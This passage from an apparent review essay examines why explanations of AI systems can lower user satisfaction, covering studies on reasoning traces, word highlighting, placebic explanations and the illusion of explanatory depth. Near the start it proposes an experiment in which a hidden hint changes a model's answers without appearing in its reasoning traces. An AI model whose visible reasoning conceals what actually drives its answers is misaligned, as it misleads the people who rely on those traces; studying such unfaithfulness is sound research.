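Hong and Roth's prediction experiment comes closer, because people had to say how GPT-4 would answer a new question. Explanations barely improved their accuracy. But the experiment combined reasoning GPT-4 wrote before its answer with justifications it wrote afterwards, so it cannot show which helped people more.

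Hong and Roth compared reasoning written before the answer with justifications written after it, by having language models use each to predict a model's behaviour. The justifications raised prediction accuracy by about one percentage point more than the reasoning did.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a clearer difference between the explanations in a model's visible answer and its raw reasoning traces. The explanations helped other models predict its behaviour more than the traces did. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the useful information may have been harder to find in the traces. Human readers might have even more trouble with the length, but only an experiment with people could confirm this, because explanations helped language models far more than they helped people in the earlier study.

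Such an experiment could also test whether traces give people false beliefs. Researchers could give the model a hint that changes its answers but doesn't appear in its traces. One group would see the answers and the traces, and the other only the answers. Both groups would then predict the model's answers to new questions with and without the hint. If the group that read the traces predicted worse, the traces would have made their mental models less accurate, even if the traces seemed clear.

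Comparing regular users with occasional ones would also be useful, given the claim that experienced users become less satisfied with more transparency. Palod and colleagues asked participants how often they used AI tools, and Felder and colleagues' participants reported using language models fairly often, averaging 3.72 out of 5. But with 18 people, or 25 in each group, the studies could detect only a very large difference between regular and occasional users.

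Palod and colleagues separated people by how well they knew each problem, not by their experience with AI. When people said they could not solve the problem, their accuracy was 46.7 per cent with the answer alone and 58.9 per cent with the full trace. When they said they already knew the answer, their accuracy was 80.0 per cent with the answer alone and 63.6 per cent with the trace. The trace may have distracted people who knew the answer, although these subgroups were small.

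## Theories of why satisfaction can fall

There are six reasons why people might like a system less after seeing more of how it works. One is that a reasoning trace may distract someone who already knows the answer. Several reasons could apply to the same person at once, but they lead to different predictions about who will be disappointed and what would help. Most of the evidence is indirect, because few experiments measured satisfaction and even fewer were designed to compare theories.

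| Theory | Who should be least pleased | What should prevent the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed errors | People who were happy with the output and can spot small mistakes | Showing fewer details, or only reliable ones |
| Lost overestimation | People who had imagined a cleverer system | Modest expectations from the start |
| Disrupted working theory | People who rely on a theory that the details contradict | An accurate explanation before they form a theory |
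| Cost of attention | People who get nothing back for their effort | Shorter explanations, or more useful ones |
| Unwanted explanation | People who had no question | Waiting until they ask |
| No control | People who see a fault and can't fix it | A way to correct the system |

### Exposed errors

A system can make small mistakes and still reach an acceptable result, and a detailed display makes those mistakes visible. This is the usual explanation for why the E-meter's colours seemed to make people who agreed with the gauge think less of the system. Springer and Whittaker quote one user who "couldn't get past" the E-meter marking "isolated", the word that expressed the user's most negative thought, as unimportant, and who therefore preferred the version without colours.

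A display that shows more is more likely to include a silly mistake. Suppose a system colours each word sensibly 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent. If it colours five words, the chance of at least one mistake is 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). If it colours 30, the chance is 79 per cent (1 − 0.95³⁰), even though its accuracy per word is the same.

But people don't always notice such mistakes. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated six job applicants with the help of an algorithm's suitability scores. The scores were accurate for three applicants and 40 per cent too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected each score. When the score was too low, the chart was also wrong, in ways that people could check against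 the applicant's CV. For example, one chart showed that the final grade had strongly lowered the score, although the applicant's grade was above average.

The researchers expected the charts to help people notice the bad scores, but people who saw the charts stayed closer to those scores than people who did not. They also felt that they understood the algorithm better (3.04 compared with 2.58 out of 5). The theory is about small mistakes behind a good result, and here the result was also wrong, so this doesn't refute it. But it suggests that exposing a mistake has little effect unless users can recognize it and bother to look. This was easier for E-meter users, who were experts on their own feelings.

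The bad scores lowered trust, and the statistical analysis indicated that this was because people had not expected them. But participants rated their trust and expectations together after each applicant, so some may have called a score unexpected because they already distrusted it.

### Lost overestimation

A vague display lets people imagine a more sophisticated system than the real one. Some E-meter users preferred the plain gauge because they wrongly believed that it considered the whole text. Springer and Whittaker also describe earlier research on KnowMe, a program that infers personality from social media posts. Its users readily trusted its judgement over their own. In another study, a participant thought that a device might detect an emotion the wearer didn't know about. People who expect this kind of insight are likely to be disappointed when an accurate explanation shows that a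 program adds up word scores.

The disappointment doesn't depend on seeing any mistakes. AuPair's taught users may have felt it when they called the recommender "simplistic".

The theory also predicts that people who expected very little will be pleasantly surprised. To test this, researchers would need to ask people what they expect before showing them anything. However, in the E-meter experiments, people who had only watched animations expected the version with colours to be more accurate. If overestimation explains why some later chose the gauge, the overestimation probably developed while they were using the gauge.

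### A disrupted working theory

People can use a system well even if their theory of how it works is wrong. An office worker who wrongly believes that her manager sets the colour of the door display by hand will still knock at sensible times. If new details about the system contradict her theory, she loses a useful theory before she has another to replace it.

This theory is the best fit for the claim about experienced users, but the MovieLens result could also reflect annoyance at the lesson.

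The clearest examples of disruption come from beginners. In the E-meter interviews, four of the 12 students thought that the colours contradicted the gauge, and they had formed their theories only minutes earlier.

Experienced users may even be less disturbed by details that conflict with their theories. People who saw the door displays kept their theories for six weeks, partly by explaining away whatever didn't fit, and years of practice might make this easier. To test this account of falling satisfaction, researchers could record each person's theory of the system, then randomly assign people to see details that fit it or conflict with it. If the account is right, satisfaction should drop mainly among people who see conflicting details, and drop more among those who have used the system longer.

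### The cost of attention

In Alan Blackwell's attention investment model, people invest attention in the hope of a return. As Kulesza and colleagues describe it, people will read even a demanding explanation if they think the benefits outweigh the effort and the risk of getting nothing. Suppose an explanation takes two minutes to read and has a one in four chance of saving ten minutes of corrections later. The expected saving is 2.5 minutes, so it is worth reading. If the chance is one in ten, the expected saving is only one minute, so readers lose a minute on average.

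The model therefore predicts that people will be dissatisfied with explanations that aren't worth the effort, whether they are long or short. Kulesza and colleagues scored 17 listeners by adding two ratings of whether the effort was worthwhile and subtracting ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration. The people with the most complete explanations had the best scores. But the groups were tiny, and the score counts effort twice, because people presumably considered their effort when rating whether it was worthwhile.

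*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) gives another reason not to judge how much effort an explanation takes by its length. People found a description of a model's architecture both hard to understand and not detailed enough. They had the same two complaints about counterfactual explanations, which researchers often praise for being simple and brief.

Workload scores often don't reflect how much attention an explanation takes. Ratings of mental demand were higher for AutoCoder's added logic and for raw reasoning traces, but not for the E-meter's colours, which some users called distracting. The questionnaire covers the whole task, and writing about an emotional experience is demanding with or without coloured words. Springer and Whittaker suggest that measuring mental load while people work might give a different result. One user would have minded the colours less with a switch to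 turn them off, so part of the problem may have been that users couldn't choose when to look at them.

Distraction probably wasn't the only reason for people's preferences. Springer and Whittaker could correctly predict about 70 per cent of people's choices between the two versions using only the accuracy ratings people gave each one.

### Explanations nobody asked for

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation follow unspoken rules, one of which is to give as much information as the situation requires and no more. Springer and Whittaker apply this to software. Users welcome an explanation after a surprise, but when everything is going well, even a short one may make them wonder why they are getting it. Similarly, a diner may start to worry about the fish if a waiter explains, unprompted, why it is safe to eat.

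Springer and Whittaker also cite the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who broke everyday social rules in "breaching experiments" to see how people would react. In one, an experimenter responded to "How are you?" by asking whether the question was about health, money, work or peace of mind, and people became exasperated. The comparison with AI explanations is rather loose, because the experimenter demanded unnecessary detail rather than offering it. A chatbot that responds to a simple request with five clarifying questions would be closer to Garfinkel's experiment.

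Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, used Grice's rules to decide what an explanation can leave out. BDI agents are programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In the paper's example, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen, from the office of a colleague called Ann, or from a shop. It takes its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it took its own card, the full answer has six parts:

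- its goal was kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- Ann was not in her office
- it ranks using its own card above using a colleague's
- it ranks kitchen coffee above shop coffee

If someone asks why the system took its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the explanation includes only that it had its own card and that it ranks using that card above using a colleague's.

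Winikoff then tested the explanations on people and found some evidence that they preferred the contrastive answers, and that these answers increased their trust and their sense of having understood. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. Grice's rule would predict these results, but contrastive answers also take less attention because they are shorter. Researchers could distinguish between the two theories by comparing answers of equal length, some to the user's question and some to a different one.

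### Faults that users can't fix

Users may find it frustrating to learn about a fault they can do nothing about. The researchers who built EluciDebug predicted this but could not test it. Bunt and colleagues collected diaries showing that people seldom want explanations of everyday systems, but this is evidence of indifference more than frustration.

*Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes research in which explanations taught people about an algorithmic system but could lower their opinion of its correctness, fairness and responsiveness to their controls. Some people may have realized how little influence they had over the system.

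A false sense of control can also please people. Springer and Whittaker cite an experiment in which users were more satisfied with their news feed when they had placebo controls, which had no effect. A company could therefore raise satisfaction by adding useless sliders, but this would give users a false belief about the system. Real control doesn't guarantee satisfaction, as AutoCoder's frustrated users showed.

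### When people examine an explanation

Many of these theories assume that people look at what an explanation contains. The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed to explain persuasion, describes two ways people respond to an argument. On the central route, they consider it carefully and compare it with what they believe. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as the speaker's attractiveness, their own mood, or the number and length of the arguments. A user on the peripheral route may be reassured simply by having an explanation, while one on the central route will notice whether it makes sense.

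Drawing partly on Kizilcec's grading experiment, Springer and Whittaker suggest that people take the peripheral route while a system meets their expectations and switch to the central route when it doesn't. This would explain why people want more information after a disappointing result.

This account is harder to reconcile with the theory of exposed errors. It predicts that E-meter users who agreed with the gauge would take the peripheral route, yet some of them examined individual words closely enough to find mistakes. The colours appeared as people typed, so they may have been hard to ignore. If so, how closely people look depends on the display's design as well as on whether the output surprises them.

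### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can be satisfied with an explanation that taught them very little. One reason is the illusion of explanatory depth, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named in 2002. It is people's overconfidence in their understanding of something, which tends to fade when they have to explain it. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (Meyers, 2024) gives zips and speedometers as examples. The illusion is stronger for mechanisms than for facts, such as the names of capitals, or procedures, such as baking.

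According to Chromik and colleagues, one cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the whole system works. A list of important features could easily encourage this assumption, since it names the parts but may not show how they interact.

Chromik and colleagues tested the illusion with an imaginary lending website. Participants saw 16 loan requests and a model's estimate of the risk that each borrower would default. Red and blue shading showed how each detail raised or lowered the estimate from a starting point of 32 per cent. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's estimated risk by seven percentage points. The shading came from SHAP, a popular method that splits a prediction into contributions from each feature.

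Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. The table shows the average ratings of 107 people who took part online and 40 who had a moderator.

| Stage | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After trying to predict its outputs | 4.63 | 4.10 |
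| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

On the eight-question test, the online group averaged 2.66 correct answers and the moderated group 2.85, compared with about 1.9 for guessing. The online participants still stayed confident until they saw their results, so their drop afterward may partly reflect disappointment with the score. The moderated group's drop after writing is closer to what Rozenblit and Keil found, because nobody had yet told these participants that they were wrong.

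The moderated group also spent longer writing (10.9 minutes compared with 6.7), which fits the idea that people find the gaps in their knowledge when they make an effort. But the researchers recruited the two groups differently, so effort may not be the reason. The study shows that people overestimated their understanding, but because everyone saw explanations before taking the test, it doesn't show that the explanations made the overestimate worse.

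*Overconfidence without Understanding* comes closer to isolating the effect of AI, although it tested students' understanding of the topics a chatbot explained, not of the chatbot itself. It divided 102 students into three groups. One asked a version of ChatGPT for explanations, another received the same texts directly, and the third had no material. The ChatGPT group showed the largest gap between how well they expected to explain the topics and how they later rated their own explanations. Their explanations were also less accurate than those of the students given the texts directly. Asking a chatbot may have made the students feel they had done more of the thinking themselves. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025) notes that searching the internet for explanations also increases the illusion.

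People can be right when they feel they understand an explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, people's ratings of how easy the explanations were matched how well they understood the information in them. But the paper warns that people may read more into a clear explanation than it specifies, so they can understand every sentence and still draw false conclusions.

### Empty explanations and unpopular safeguards

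*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that adding explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving understanding or performance. "Placebic" explanations, which give an empty reason, are an extreme case. The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent of people agreed without hearing a reason, 94 per cent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies".

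Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, compared real and empty explanations in a mock-up of a meal-planning app. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The median rating of trust in the algorithm and its recommendations was 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. The median ratings of how well people felt they understood the algorithm's processing of the data were 3, 4 and 4, respectively.

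Participants were planning meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.087).

The explanations also had some content. One group was told that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". This gave no real reason but did promise a good outcome, and the four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

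A bad explanation can also put people off. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. They gave some participants "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked. These participants were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. People tended to go with their own intuition, and it is probably easier to have an opinion about a song than about a calorie calculation.

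Designs that help people can also be unpopular. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as having them make their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong), but people liked them less. Choosing a design by satisfaction alone would probably have ruled out the ones that worked best.

Results may also depend on personality. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, lists "need for cognition", or how motivated someone is to think hard, among the traits that can change an explanation's effect. People with a high need for cognition might be less bothered by an extra step.

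### Lower satisfaction as a correction

A driver who learns that her navigation app ignores road closures should probably like it less. Her lower rating would then be a sign that the explanation had worked, and a designer who tried to restore the old rating would be trying to restore her mistaken view of the app. A drop in satisfaction therefore doesn't always mean that transparency has failed, but this argument applies only if the user has learned something true and reacted in proportion.

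Suppose the app is right 70 per cent of the time and the driver believes it is right 90 per cent of the time. If an explanation lowers her estimate to 75 per cent, her error shrinks from 20 points to 5. If she overcorrects to 40 per cent, her error grows to 30 points. Even with an accurate estimate, she may choose badly, for example by abandoning the app for her own guesses, which are right only half the time.

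*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that explanations lowered people's trust in a classifier that was right 97 per cent of the time but made no difference to their trust in one that was right 3 per cent of the time. Such results can be hard to interpret. The explanations seem to have made people's trust less accurate, but people already distrusted the bad classifier, so their trust in it had little room to fall. The more faithful explanations of the good classifier showed that it relied on statistical associations rather than causes, which is a fair reason to doubt that it would do as well on different material. The other explanations were random, so they gave people no good reason to change their minds.

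A single satisfaction rating can't distinguish a correction from annoyance. The table lists measurements that could.

| Measurement | If the drop is a correction | If the drop is annoyance |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how often the system is right | Moves closer to the truth | Stays about the same |
| Use of the system's advice | Falls mostly where the advice is bad | Stays the same, or falls everywhere |
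| Separate ratings of the outputs and the display | The outputs lose more | The display loses more |
| An equally long explanation of a better system | Little or no drop | A similar drop |
| Rating after the explanation is gone | Stays lower | Recovers |

The comparison with a better system is the most useful, because it changes the number of real faults while keeping the effort of reading the same. The last measurement is the weakest, because people may also recover from a disrupted theory by forming a better one, or forget what they learned. More than one cause is probably at work. Some users learned from the E-meter's colours that it ignored context, which was true and worth knowing, while others found the colours annoying.

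### Remedies

Springer and Whittaker recommend progressive disclosure: showing little detail at first and more when the user asks for it. Designers have done this with menus and controls since the Xerox Star, an office computer from the early 1980s, so that beginners would make fewer mistakes. A redesigned E-meter would at first show only the gauge and a button. Pressing the button once would bring up a sentence explaining that the rating came from positive and negative words. The next press would highlight the few words that mattered most, and later presses would show the remaining words and how the researchers collected the data.

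Some people would use the button. One student in the interviews, who had already seen all the colours, tried to press it again and said "Damn it" on learning there was nothing more.

Progressive disclosure should help if users are dissatisfied because explanations take attention or are unwanted, since users decide when to read them. It also hides small errors until someone looks for them. But it does little to correct users who overestimate the system. The E-meter users who thought the gauge understood context had no reason to ask how it worked, though they most needed to know. Judging by Bunt's diaries, most users of everyday systems might never ask for an explanation. A designer could reduce this problem by stating the main limitation at the start, for example that the gauge scores each word separately, and explaining the rest on request.

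Springer and Whittaker proposed the redesign from their interviews and preference data but did not test it in those studies. A similar design, which showed reasoning traces in blocks that open when clicked, reduced workload. But it also added summaries, so the reduction may not have come from hiding the detail.

Kulesza and colleagues suggest instead that users start with the reason for one song and then have the option of an overview of the whole system. This suits people's habits, since their participants mostly read about individual songs. They also describe the Surprise-Explain-Reward method, which researchers have used to get people to test their spreadsheets. The program shows an odd value to make the user curious, explains how testing would help, and rewards the effort with fewer mistakes. The surprise gives the user a question before the explanation arrives, as Grice's rule requires,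 and the reward makes her attention worthwhile.

Another option, which Springer and Whittaker suggest, is to highlight only the words that the system is very confident about. Users would see fewer highlights that look wrong, but the explanation would be less complete, and they might think the system is more reliable than it is. That could be acceptable for a mood gauge, but it would be dangerous if the hidden words were the ones that led to a wrong diagnosis.

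Springer and Whittaker accept that satisfaction shouldn't always be the goal. They suggest that a medical system might deliberately lead doctors to question its predictions instead of deferring to them. Judging by the results of Buçinca and colleagues, doctors might well dislike such a system even if it prevented mistakes.
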